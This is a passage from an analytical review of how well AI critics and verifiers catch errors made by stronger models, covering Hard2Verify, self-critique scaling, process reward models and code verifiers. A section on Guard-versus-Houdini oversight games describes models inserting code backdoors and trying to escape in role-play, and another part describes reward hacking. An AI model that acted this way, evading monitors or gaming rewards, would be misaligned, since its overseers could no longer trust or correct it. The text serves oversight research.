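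Three policies are too few for this ordering to settle much. The comparison also isn't limited to problems that all three got wrong, and a policy that fails on nearly every problem must also fail on easier ones. The steps aren't independent either. Flawed solutions averaged about five wrong steps, and a critic that accepts the first will probably accept the ones that follow from it.

Pandit and colleagues also compared scores on their benchmark, Hard2Verify, with scores on ProcessBench. At naming the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 and 2.5. These drops can't be attributed to stronger policies alone, because the problems and the grading also differ. ProcessBench includes grade-school and high-school mathematics, and only about 10% of its problems are open-ended, with no short final answer to check. On Hard2Verify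 the share is 78.5%, so a critic gets little help from remembering answers from its training. Hard2Verify is also stricter about justification. It counts a step as wrong if it applies a theorem without meeting its conditions, even if the conclusion is true. The comparison shows that a good ProcessBench score is a poor guide to how a critic will do on frontier proofs, but it doesn't show which change caused the drops.

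### Rejecting a proof and finding the error

GPT-5 scored 89.5 at judging whole solutions and 69.7 at naming the first error. Part of this gap comes from the difference in prompts. For the first score, the critic labelled every step, and the solution failed if any label was "no". For the second, a different prompt asked directly for the number of the first wrong step. When Pandit and colleagues instead took the first error from the step-by-step labels, GPT-5's score rose to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5 to 62.8. Weaker critics often did worse this way, with Seed-OSS-36B falling from 45.2 to 33.6. The researchers suspect that labelling every step makes a critic inspect each one more closely, which helps only if the critic is good enough to judge them.

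We can calculate from the published scores how often a critic rejected a flawed solution for the right reason. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, and its first flag was on the first real error in 107 of those (72%). Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 143 and located the first error in 81 (57%), while Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 93 and located it in 38 (41%). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are therefore nearly equal for an overseer who uses only the verdicts, but considerably different for one who has to check the flagged step.

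A critic that flags the wrong step can still be useful if that step depends on the error, because a careful reader may trace the problem back. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), which tests critics on both ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, treats flagging the wrong step as a separate kind of mistake.

Dividing a proof into smaller pieces may help critics locate errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof as separate modules, checks each one, and translates the reports back into step labels. One of its measures is the share of proofs in which the critic finds every known error. On that measure, the method beat its baseline on a benchmark built from research papers but only matched it on Hard2Verify.

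### Whether models verify better than they solve

Pandit and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each review its own solutions. For each solution, they recorded the share of steps that experts marked as right (the solve rate) and the share on which the critic agreed with the experts (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. They concluded that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that critics may not need to be as powerful as the models they review.

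The trouble is that a critic can score well on this comparison without finding many errors. A critic that approves every step agrees with the experts exactly as often as the steps are right, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. To come out ahead, a critic only has to improve on approving everything. Let s be the share of right steps, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. The critic agrees with the experts on the right steps it accepts and on the wrong steps it flags, so the verification rate V is

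$$V = s(1-f) + (1-s)c$$

and its lead over the solve rate is

$$V - s = (1-s)c - sf$$

The first term is what the critic gains by flagging wrong steps, and the second is what it loses by flagging right ones. For a good critic, with c = 0.8 and f = 0.07, the lead is +0.30 if 58% of the steps are right, as in Hard2Verify. If 98% are right, the same critic's lead is −0.05. The lead is zero when s = c/(c + f), which is about 92% for this critic.

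A poor critic can also have a comfortable lead. Claude Sonnet 4 missed more than half of the wrong steps, but a critic with its rates would come out 17 percentage points ahead on this benchmark. Even Llama-3.3-70B's rates would give a lead of about 3 points. (These calculations use each critic's average over all three policies. The rates for self-review may differ.)

A positive lead is therefore weak evidence that verifying is easier than solving. It mostly reflects how many errors the solutions contain, so as policies improve, a critic whose catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same will lose its lead and eventually fall behind. Falling behind would also be weak evidence that verifying had become harder. The two rates are a better guide because neither depends directly on how common errors are. Judged by these rates, the paper is less encouraging about weak critics, since their ranking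 roughly follows their ability to solve hard mathematics problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic may need a certain level of this ability before it can verify at all.

### Critics from 2026

Newer models have the same weakness, though it is less severe. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on three collections of model-written olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. The critics judged whether each proof was fully correct without seeing a reference solution. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models rejected correct proofs about as often as the frontier models did, but they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often on average.

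The paper describes two ways critics let a flawed proof through. A critic may repeat the faulty argument and accept it, or it may identify a gap, supply the missing argument itself and judge the proof as if it had included that argument. The second failure is easy to overlook in an experiment that scores only verdicts, because the critic's reasoning may contain better mathematics than the proof. Naik and colleagues report that both failures were common in all the models whose missed errors they examined.

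Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had 20 models grade solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad on the contest's scale of 0 to 7. For the human-made test set of 48 solutions, people planted errors in reference solutions to cost a chosen number of points. Two human graders agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the human grades. So critics from 2026 still have room to improve, even on errors that people invented.

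Neither study repeats the central experiment with current models. Naik and colleagues' main results combine proofs by different policies, so they compare weak and strong critics but don't separate weak policies' errors from strong ones'. Ospanov and colleagues chose the errors themselves, so their test controls the type and severity of errors but doesn't measure the effect of the policy's strength. The finding that weak critics miss errors by approving too much has held up with newer models. The best evidence that a stronger policy's errors are harder to catch is still from 2025.

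### Giving the critic more time to reason

A developer who cannot get a better critic can let the existing one reason for longer, which worked well on Hard2Verify. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of OpenAI's open models from low to high, balanced F1 on single steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5 improved by about 12% of its starting score.

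Many quick reviews did not match one long review. The team took a majority vote on each step across up to 16 low-effort reviews by gpt-oss-20B, which barely changed the score. They suggest that a critic has to check a proof in order, so combining rushed judgements doesn't produce a careful one. There may also be a statistical reason, since voting makes a critic more consistent but doesn't help it find the errors it usually misses. If a critic catches a particular error in 70% of its reviews, a majority of 15 independent reviews will catch it about 95% of the time. If it catches the error in only 30% of its reviews, the majority will miss it about 95% of the time.

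Critics can find more errors when their reviews use different instructions. Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that would make gpt-oss-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The search produced twelve, including one that tells the critic to repair the proof and reject it if the repair is substantial. This prompt uses the critic's habit of filling gaps to test the proof. At least one of the twelve prompts led the critic to the right error in all but a few proofs, while the strictest prompt alone did so in 108. So the model could already find most of these errors when given a suitable prompt.

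However, an overseer would not know which of the twelve critiques to believe, and some of the prompts had false-alarm rates of up to 37%. The answer key also came mostly from another model, GPT-5 Mini, and the researchers checked only 15 of its 140 entries. To get a usable critic, they ran a second search for a set of twelve reviews, rejecting a proof if at least five were negative. This raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B on one collection from 75.5% to 85.2%, above both frontier models. The result shows that a small critic can make up for its size with more work, but size may still matter because the frontier models were not given the same twelve reviews.

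Ospanov and colleagues use the extra computation to have a model write a justification for every grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate how fair each one is. The model gives more ratings to grades that look promising or uncertain. Compared with an earlier automatic grader, the method improved a standard measure of agreement with human grades by 26.4% and cut the grading error by 14%.

These methods raise a critic's performance, but they may not stop it from declining as policies improve. The closest test is in an appendix by Zhou and colleagues, who repeated their experiment with two critics that reason at length before giving a verdict, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode. The catch rate still fell as the policies got stronger. These critics also caught more errors on easy problems than on hard ones, a pattern absent in critics without extended reasoning. Zhou and colleagues compared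 policies on the same problems, so their figures capture only the effect of the policy's strength. Outside such experiments, a strong policy makes most of its errors on hard problems, so a reasoning critic would face both a stronger policy and harder problems.

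## How critique improves with model size compared with generation

A matched critic improves along with the policy, but it keeps up only if its gains offset the policy's. Zhou and colleagues found that models that solve more problems usually also judge answers better, up to a point. This finding doesn't show whether the critic improves enough, or whether it gets better at naming flaws as well as detecting them.

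### Larger models reviewing their own answers

The first of these measurements came in 2022, when Saunders and colleagues trained each of five pretrained models of different strengths to write answers, judge whether an answer had any flaw, and criticize answers in words. They used only supervised learning, in which a model imitates human examples. The models had different pretraining data, which made their sizes hard to compare, so the team ranked them by how well they predicted human-written examples after training.

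The main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, a summary describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique objects that the summary doesn't say the kingdom is in a video game. Human labelers decided whether each critique was valid and helpful. A helpful critique has to name something wrong with the summary, so this test is stricter than asking only for a verdict, but the critic doesn't have to find the worst flaw or all of them.

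Larger models' summaries were harder to criticize. Labelers found no flaws in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% of the worst models'. Larger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often, both across all summaries and across only those in which a labeler had found a flaw. When the models criticized each other's summaries, any given critic did worse on those by larger models, much as Zhou and colleagues found three years later. Larger critics, however, did better on any given model's summaries. Self-critique improved with size because the critic's gains outweighed the added difficulty.

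Labelers were fairly generous about what counted as helpful. In a random sample of the best model's critiques, they approved one that only corrected "principals" to "principles" in a summary about human rights. Human critiques were still clearly more helpful than the best model's.

A more serious problem with the count limited to flawed summaries is that it includes only summaries in which labelers had found a flaw themselves. If they missed the flaw, the summary was left out, and the critic was not penalized for missing it too. A separate experiment with longer passages suggests that labelers missed many flaws. Working alone, they criticized 54% of the best model's summaries, but when they could also see eight critiques by the same model, they criticized 78%. Many of the additional flaws were minor, and labelers may have accepted some false criticisms because they sounded right.

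To check for this, the team had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and record what it was. Labelers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The critiques did help, since labelers found more of the flaws and the share of their criticisms that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed (73% alone and 71% with help). But people working alone missed nearly three quarters of the well-hidden flaws, so a count based on what they notice is weak evidence about self-critique on subtle errors, which may make up a growing share of errors as the policy improves.

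The researchers had doubts about whether the trend would last. They also noted that their training data contained more critiques of larger models' outputs, which could have favoured the larger models, although they believed the effect was minimal.

The results were also less clear on four artificial tasks, where a program could check both the answers and the critiques. The models had to add two six-digit numbers, find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula (3-SAT), put words in alphabetical order, or answer reading-comprehension questions. These tasks test localization more directly. If a model added 505,579 and 900,050 and got 1,505,629, for example, a valid critique was that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. For 3-SAT, the critic had to name a clause that the proposed values failed to satisfy. Larger models still generally wrote valid critiques of their own wrong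 answers more often, but less consistently. Each model had learned from critiques of its own answers, so the models differed in training data as well as size.

A year later, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, got worse results from models with no special training as critics. They assembled 3,000 model-written answers to school mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions that invite common misconceptions. The critics wrote an analysis and then a verdict, but the study scored only the verdict, so it didn't test whether they could locate errors. On mathematics and the misconception questions, small and medium-sized models did about as well as guessing. Among the models with only pretraining, just the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 did clearly better, and even it judged only 54% of the programs correctly. The test was harder than ordinary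 review because the team had chosen wrong answers likely to fool a critic, such as the most common wrong answer to a problem or a program that passed most of its tests. Critics have improved a lot since then, so these low scores are mainly of historical interest.

The differences between subjects may be more lasting. When PaLM 2 models reviewed their own answers, larger models did better on mathematics, but models of every size stayed close to chance on the misconception questions. Luo and colleagues suggest that mathematical mistakes are mostly slips in reasoning or calculation, which a model can catch on review. They suggest that wrong answers to the misconception questions came from false beliefs, which also mislead the model when it acts as critic. If they are right, making a model larger improves its self-critique mainly where its errors are slips.

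### Sensing a flaw and naming it

To measure the discriminator-critique gap, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model: producing answers (the generator), judging whether an answer is flawed (the discriminator) and saying what the flaw is (the critique). These abilities have different kinds of output, so the team put them on one scale by using the discriminator and the critiques to choose between answers:

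1. For the generator, take one answer to each question and measure the average quality.
2. For the discriminator, have the model write two answers to the same question and estimate how likely each is to be flawed. Keep the one with the lower estimate, and measure the average quality of the answers kept.
3. For the critiques, have the model write two answers and a critique of each. A person checks whether the critiques are valid and how serious they are (a program does this for the artificial tasks). Keep the answer with the less serious valid criticism, and measure the average quality again.

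The gap is the result of step 2 minus the result of step 3.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, the two answers to a question are independent, and neither method ever faults a correct answer. Then both answers are correct in a quarter of the pairs and both are wrong in another quarter, so the choice matters only in the remaining half. Choosing at random gives a correct answer 50% of the time.

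Suppose the discriminator catches 90% of bad answers. In a mixed pair, it picks the correct answer whenever it catches the bad one and guesses otherwise. Half of those guesses are right, so it succeeds in 90% + 5% = 95% of mixed pairs. Overall, the answer it keeps is correct 25% + 0.95 × 50% = 72.5% of the time. If the model's critiques expose only 60% of bad answers, the same calculation gives 80% of mixed pairs and 65% overall, 7.5 percentage points below the discriminator. Even a perfect judge would reach only 75%, because a quarter of the pairs contain no correct answer.

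More generally, let p be the share of correct answers, and let d and c be the shares of bad answers that the discriminator and the critiques catch. Under the same assumptions,

$$\text{gap} = p\,(1-p)\,(d-c)$$

On summaries, choosing with the discriminator worked better than choosing with critiques, and the gap stayed roughly constant across the five models. On the artificial tasks, the gap varied in size and direction. The discriminator did better on 3-SAT, while critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. The paper's appendix also lists alphabetizing among the tasks where critiques did better, but the main text does not. The gap may have fallen with model size on most of these tasks, though it rose on reading comprehension. Where the gap is positive, some of the fall could come simply from more answers being correct. If 90% of answers are correct, the catch rates in the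 example give a gap of only 2.7 points.

Critiques can do better than the discriminator, even though a model presumably has to detect a flaw to name it. This is probably because someone checks the critiques. A critic can name a digit that it is unsure about, and if the digit is correct, the checker discards the critique without penalty, whereas the discriminator gets no such help. The result on summaries is more informative because critiques did worse there despite this advantage.

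Even so, the models may not have detected the specific flaws missing from their critiques. Saunders and colleagues point out that some labelers' answers attract more criticism than others', and that a discriminator could predict from the writing style which labeler an answer resembles. This could let it do better than the critiques without detecting any flaw that a critique could name.

Writing more critiques helped but did not clearly close the gap. People chose better answers when they saw eight critiques of each one, but they still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. In another test, the largest model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. The model scored its own critiques for helpfulness, with no person checking them, and the team used the highest score as a sign that the summary was bad. This worked better as the model wrote more critiques, but performance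 levelled off below the discriminator's.

Self-critique can improve a lot without changing the gap. Suppose that a small model's discriminator catches 60% of bad answers and its critiques expose 30%, while a large model reaches 90% and 60%, as in the example. If half of each model's answers are correct, the gap is 7.5 points for both. The large model's overseer gets much better critiques, but for at least 30% of the bad answers, the model's discriminator catches the answer and its critiques still don't expose what is wrong. GPT-5 had a related weakness on Hard2Verify, where it sometimes rejected a flawed proof without locating the first error.

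### What verification gains from more training

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covered many more models but tested verdicts and scores rather than critiques. The team used several generations of the open Qwen, Llama and Yi models. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem, judged them, and kept those it approved or scored highly. The team calls the resulting improvement in accuracy the generation-verification gap. It is similar to the difference between the generator and the discriminator in the earlier study.

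On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from filtering their own answers. Across the larger models, the gain in percentage points had no steady trend, but a relative version of it rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining, at least when the verifier reasoned in writing before giving a score. If p is the accuracy before filtering and p′ the accuracy after it, the relative gap for a problem is

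$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{p'-p}{1-p}$$

This is the fraction of the error rate that filtering removes. It is tempting to conclude that verification improves faster than generation, but the relative gap can rise even if the verifier doesn't improve at all. Here is a verifier that always catches half of the wrong answers and never rejects a correct one:

| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering | Gain in percentage points | Relative gap |
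|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 | 16.7% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 33.3% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 47.4% |

The relative gap nearly triples only because the policy gets better. The trend Song and colleagues found could therefore occur with a constant catch rate. It does suggest that a matched critic's catch rate didn't fall sharply as these models grew, because a large enough drop would have reversed the trend. Pandit and colleagues' comparison of verifying with solving on Hard2Verify also depended heavily on how common errors were.

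The team then varied the verifier and the policy separately within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. Filtering a given policy's answers produced larger gains with larger verifiers, but the gains from a given verifier shrank as the policy grew. The researchers attribute this decline to errors that are harder to detect. The table suggests that it could also be explained by an accurate policy leaving few errors to remove. Zhou and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on whether errors become harder to detect because it measured the catch rate directly.

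Some tasks, such as sudoku, are easy to check in theory but hard for small models to check in practice. On four-by-four puzzles, only the largest models gained much from checking their own solutions. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its solutions with its own checks raised its accuracy to about 26%. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing. The researchers suspect that pretraining taught most models how to check mathematics but not sudoku.

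On trivia questions, filtering gained less than one percentage point at any model size. Song and colleagues' explanation is that a model either has learned the relevant fact or hasn't, so checking adds little. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a more complicated pattern. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. During training, they tested whether the models could supply a fact, confirm it, and reject a plausible false version. Confirming and rejecting required the models only to judge whether a statement was true, not to locate an error.

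The models consistently learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. The gap between the two abilities then closed as both approached their limits. It closed sooner in larger models, although one small model kept a gap throughout. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models fit the same sequence. On questions about past stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, these models could neither recall nor verify the most obscure facts. They could verify some better-known facts that they couldn't recall, and they did both well with the best-known ones. For simple facts, then, a model seems to be better at verifying than recalling only until it knows the fact well.

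The two studies tested different kinds of wrong answer, which may explain why only one found a clear gap. Davidson and colleagues mostly used false statements prepared in advance, whereas the models in *Mind the Gap* judged their own wrong answers, which they were already inclined to give. A critic built from the policy also has to judge errors it is inclined to make, which is harder.

Verification can also fall behind generation when facts change. Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on new answers to the same questions. The models stopped giving the old answers but still confirmed them, along with the new ones. A critic built from such a model might approve outdated claims that the policy no longer makes.

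Larger models also don't keep their lead in verification for longer once training uses it. Song and colleagues trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on answers that had passed the models' own filters, then repeated the process. The benefit of filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers also became less varied. It solved more problems than before when given a few attempts at each, but fewer when given many. The team suggests that the verifier may have failed to recognize rare correct answers, so training reinforced common wrong ones.

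### Overseeing a model that tries to win

The policies discussed so far made mistakes without trying to get them past the critic. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a model that tries to defeat it, the Houdini. It measures how the Guard's win rate changes with the abilities of the two sides.

The team rated up to 14 models in each of four games with Elo scores, the system used in chess. Each model has one score as Guard, E_G, and another as Houdini, E_H. The Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference:

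$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

The team measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They estimated how fast a model's score in each role rises with its general ability. They expected the score to rise in a straight line between two plateaus, one for models too weak to play and one for models so strong that more ability no longer raises their score.

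Whether the Guard keeps up depends on how these two rates compare. As an invented example, suppose the two players start out even, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to the Guard's score but only half a point to the Houdini's. If both gain 100 points of general ability, the Guard's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 57%. If the Houdini gains 100 points while the Guard stays the same, the Guard's chance falls to about 43%.

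The results for the four games were:

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success when the Houdini is 400 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Tell whether a program has a backdoor | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

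In three of the games, a matched Guard would win more often as models improve. But overseeing a much stronger model is hard, as the low success rates in the last column show. The rates are low even though the estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The whole chain fails if any step does, and the calculation uses the number of steps that gives the best chance of success. Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who tosses a coin also wins half the time. The figures are also extrapolations, since the models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability.

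Backdoor Code is the closest of these games to a critic's work. The Houdini alters a program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output for one secret input. The Guard has to say whether there is a backdoor but not where it is, so the game doesn't test localization. The published rules also have no penalty for flagging clean code, so a Guard that flagged every program would do well.

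Stronger Houdinis won more often, but only because they were better at making backdoors that worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a stronger model had written it. This seems to conflict with the finding that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. But these backdoors only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to people, so the result may not hold for subtler ones. Engels and colleagues also told the models to play the adversary, and they note that a model trained to behave that way over time would be a more realistic test.

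### Larger critics in studies from 2026

A larger critic can find more errors without improving the final answers. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) varies the sizes of the policy, the critic, and a refiner that revises the policy's answer in response to the critique, then measures the quality of the revised answers. Across five benchmarks and two model families, the critic's size made less difference than the policy's or the refiner's. Even with a critic of 0.6 billion parameters, the revised answers were better than the policy's first answers.

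In a sample of the critiques, a critic with 32 billion parameters detected more errors than the smallest one. But where the large critic was right, the small critic's feedback was usually sound too, even if it missed some errors. The refiner may not have made full use of the extra errors the large critic found. A small critic might therefore be enough for a developer who only wants better answers. An overseer who needs to know what is still wrong with an answer can't rely on this result, because the errors the small critic misses may remain in the revised answer.

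*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* describes a case in which the larger critic's advice was too ambitious for the model that had to follow it. Critics with 8 and 32 billion parameters reviewed a martial-arts story, and the same 8-billion-parameter model revised it each time. The larger critic's review scored higher for quality (9.00 against 8.33) but much lower for how closely the reviser followed it (3.50 against 8.75). The smaller critic suggested local changes, while the larger one suggested reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue together, and the reviser adopted only isolated parts of that advice. The researchers looked specifically for cases like this, so the example shows how a better critique can be less useful but not how often that happens.

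Training may matter as much as size for localization, at least among small models. *SCOPE* (2026) tests whether models can find the wrong steps in attempts at simulated online shopping and household tasks. A model with 7 billion parameters did better than one with 3 billion on most measures. But after training on examples of error analysis, the smaller model scored higher than the untrained larger one on micro-F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of errors found. The kind of training also mattered. A model trained to review whole attempts in hindsight was much worse at finding the wrong step than one trained to analyse individual steps. A developer can therefore improve localization without a larger model, but two sizes are too few to show whether localization keeps pace with the model being reviewed as models grow.

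## Whether critics trained on weaker models' mistakes find stronger models' mistakes

Training can improve a small critic more than making it larger, but a critic can train only on mistakes that some model has already made. A developer with a new, stronger model will therefore often have only a critic trained on the mistakes of an older, weaker one. The better that critic finds the new model's mistakes, the less often the developer has to collect and label new errors.

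### What a critic learns from its examples

Training rewards a critic for telling sound outputs from flawed ones, whichever features it uses. If most of the flawed solutions in its training data contain an arithmetic error or a contradiction, it can do well by learning to look for those and little else. Such a critic will do worse on a stronger model's answers, because Zhou and colleagues found that these contain fewer surface errors, and the critic has seen few examples of the errors that remain. CriticGPT faced a similar change, since it was trained on bugs that people had inserted and then had to find bugs that models had made.

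A critic can also raise more false alarms when it reviews a new model. A weak model might try an unusual substitution mostly when it is failing to solve a problem, so a critic trained on that model's solutions learns to treat such steps as likely errors. A stronger model may use the same substitution correctly, and the critic will flag it anyway.

Some critics miss errors because they have learned the wrong cues, and others because they can't follow the reasoning at all. In both cases, the overseer sees a flawed proof that the critic approved. New training examples would help the first kind of critic but do little for the second, which needs a stronger base model or more time to think. A researcher could tell the two apart by retraining the critic on errors from the stronger model it reviews and checking whether its catch rate recovers. The transfer tests described below mostly lack that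 comparison.

### Step scores learned from a weaker model

One early test used process reward models, which score every step of a solution. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-MetaMath-7B, a small model tuned for mathematics, write 15 solutions to each training problem. To label a step, they had the same model continue from it 16 times and checked how often it reached the known answer. They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict the labels.

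A simple label would be p, the share of continuations that succeed. The team's label gives the successes extra weight, controlled by a number η:

$$r = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\ln\bigl[(1-p) + p\,e^{\eta}\bigr]$$

If the Mistral model succeeds in only 1 of 16 attempts from a correct but difficult step, the step gets a label of 0.17 with η = 2, the team's setting for this model. If a stronger model succeeded in 12 of 16 attempts from the same step, the label would be 0.88. The label therefore depends on the ability of the model that continues the solution as well as on whether the step is correct.

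To test a reward model, the team had a policy write N solutions to a problem. The reward model gave each solution the score of its worst step, and the highest-scoring solution counted as the answer. The table shows the results on 500 competition-style problems. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the fraction by which choosing among 64 solutions reduced the error rate, compared with taking a single answer.

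| Policy | Source of the reward model's training data | One answer | Best of 4 | Best of 64 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | Same model | 29.4% | 34.8% | 41.3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Same model | 42.8% | 50.8% | 53.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Mistral-MetaMath-7B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 57.0% | 12% |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.4% | 12% |

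The reward models still helped with policies stronger than the ones they had learned from, but removed a smaller share of the errors. The drop was larger on easier, grade-school problems. The reward model trained on Mistral data removed 52% of the Mistral model's errors and 21% of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's.

Some of this loss may have causes other than the training data. Selection works only if at least one of the 64 solutions is right, and a stronger policy's remaining failures are often on problems where all 64 are wrong. The study has no reward model trained on the stronger policy's own solutions for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from training on a weaker policy's solutions.

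Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to how they made the labels. The reward model gives low scores to steps from which the weak model could not finish, even though a stronger model might have. This explanation concerns false alarms on sound steps and leaves open whether the reward model also missed more of the stronger policy's errors.

The team also saw signs of reward hacking, where having more solutions to choose from makes it more likely that the reward model gives a wrong one a high score. With OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B as the policy, accuracy stopped rising after eight solutions. This can also happen without a change of policy. A 1-billion-parameter reward model, trained and tested on the Mistral model's solutions, peaked at 37.0% accuracy with 16 solutions and fell to 36.3% with 64. A clearer sign of a transfer problem came from a reward model that gave each solution a single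 overall score. Its accuracy kept rising up to 64 solutions with the Mistral policy, but with DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL it fell from 55.2% at 16 solutions to 53.4% at 64.

None of these figures measures how well a reward model locates errors. A reward model can pick the right solution because that solution resembles ones that succeeded before, or because it gave the wrong solutions a low score at some harmless step. An overseer who wants to know where a rejected solution went wrong would need a separate test.

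### Critics and verifiers for programs

Written critiques from a critic trained on a weaker model's programs have also helped a stronger model. In early 2025, Xie and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as a critic, using only programs that model had written, and then used it to review programs by GPT-4o. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, GPT-4o solved 20.6% alone, 23.0% after one round of critique and revision, and 25.5% after five. The critic's training mattered, because critiques from the same Qwen model without it lowered GPT-4o's score slightly, to 20.2%. GPT-4o's critiques of its own programs raised its score only to 21.0%.

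With the Qwen model as the policy, the gains were larger, from 7.9% to 11.8% after one round and 16.2% after five. But the smaller gains with GPT-4o don't necessarily mean that the critic was worse at reviewing its programs. We can calculate from the published figures what one round of critique did to right and wrong programs separately:

| Policy | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs broken |
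|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5.1% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 12.4% |

By these rates, the critic did about as well with the stronger policy as with the weaker one. The gain was smaller partly because GPT-4o started with more correct programs, which a bad critique could lead it to break. However, each policy revised its own programs, and a stronger policy can do more with a vague critique. The repair rates could therefore be similar even if the critic located fewer of GPT-4o's bugs.

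On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, training the critic improved results with the Qwen policy (33.2%, against 32.1% with the untrained critic) but worsened them with GPT-4o (33.4% against 35.4%). The team's claim that a weaker critic can guide a stronger policy therefore has good support on another benchmark but little on LiveCodeBench.

In a more controlled test, *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, January 2026) trained code verifiers of three sizes with reinforcement learning. Given two to five programs by the same model, a verifier had to pick the only one that passed every test, without running any of them. All the training programs came from four fairly weak models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters. One of the test sets used programs from larger models in the same four families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters. No programming problem appeared in both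 training and testing.

The team also varied how many tests the incorrect programs failed. Those used in training failed at least half of their tests, while those in one evaluation set passed between 70% and 90%. The table shows how often the best verifier of each size picked the correct program. Guessing would pick it 32% of the time.

| Verifier's size (parameters) | Weak models' programs, large errors | Stronger models' programs, large errors | Weak models' programs, small errors |
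|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% |

The largest verifier scored about 4 percentage points lower on stronger models' programs than on weak models' programs, though it ranked all the programs from best to worst equally well for both groups. It scored 21 points lower when tested on smaller errors by the same weak models.

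Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that their verifiers are robust to stronger models and contrast this with Zhou and colleagues' findings, but the two results may not conflict. The stronger models' wrong programs also had to fail at least half of their tests, so the experiment left out the subtle errors that are supposed to make strong models hard to review. It shows that verifiers can handle programs from a new model when the errors are large. The testbed has no set of nearly correct programs by strong models, which is the case a developer would most want to know about.

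The experiments also give some evidence on whether these verifiers missed small errors because they lacked examples or because they lacked ability. Every verifier had the same training data, but the team varied how long the verifiers could reason during training. Raising the limit from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) improved the largest verifier's score on small errors from 54.6% to 66.8%. This added no new examples of small errors, so a good part of the earlier failure must have had a cause other than a lack of examples.

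Longer reasoning also made the verifiers depend less on appearances. The team used known biases of models that act as judges to make wrong programs look better and right ones look worse. These changes lowered the largest verifier's score by 15 points with the shorter reasoning limit, but by only about 4 with the longer one. A verifier that works through the code seems to rely less on cues that change from one policy to the next, although even the best one still did much worse on small errors.

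Picking the best program from a list also doesn't test whether a verifier can locate errors. It is easier than ordinary review in one respect, because the verifier can rely on exactly one program being correct, whereas a critic reviewing a single program has to decide whether it contains any errors.

### Training on errors that keep changing

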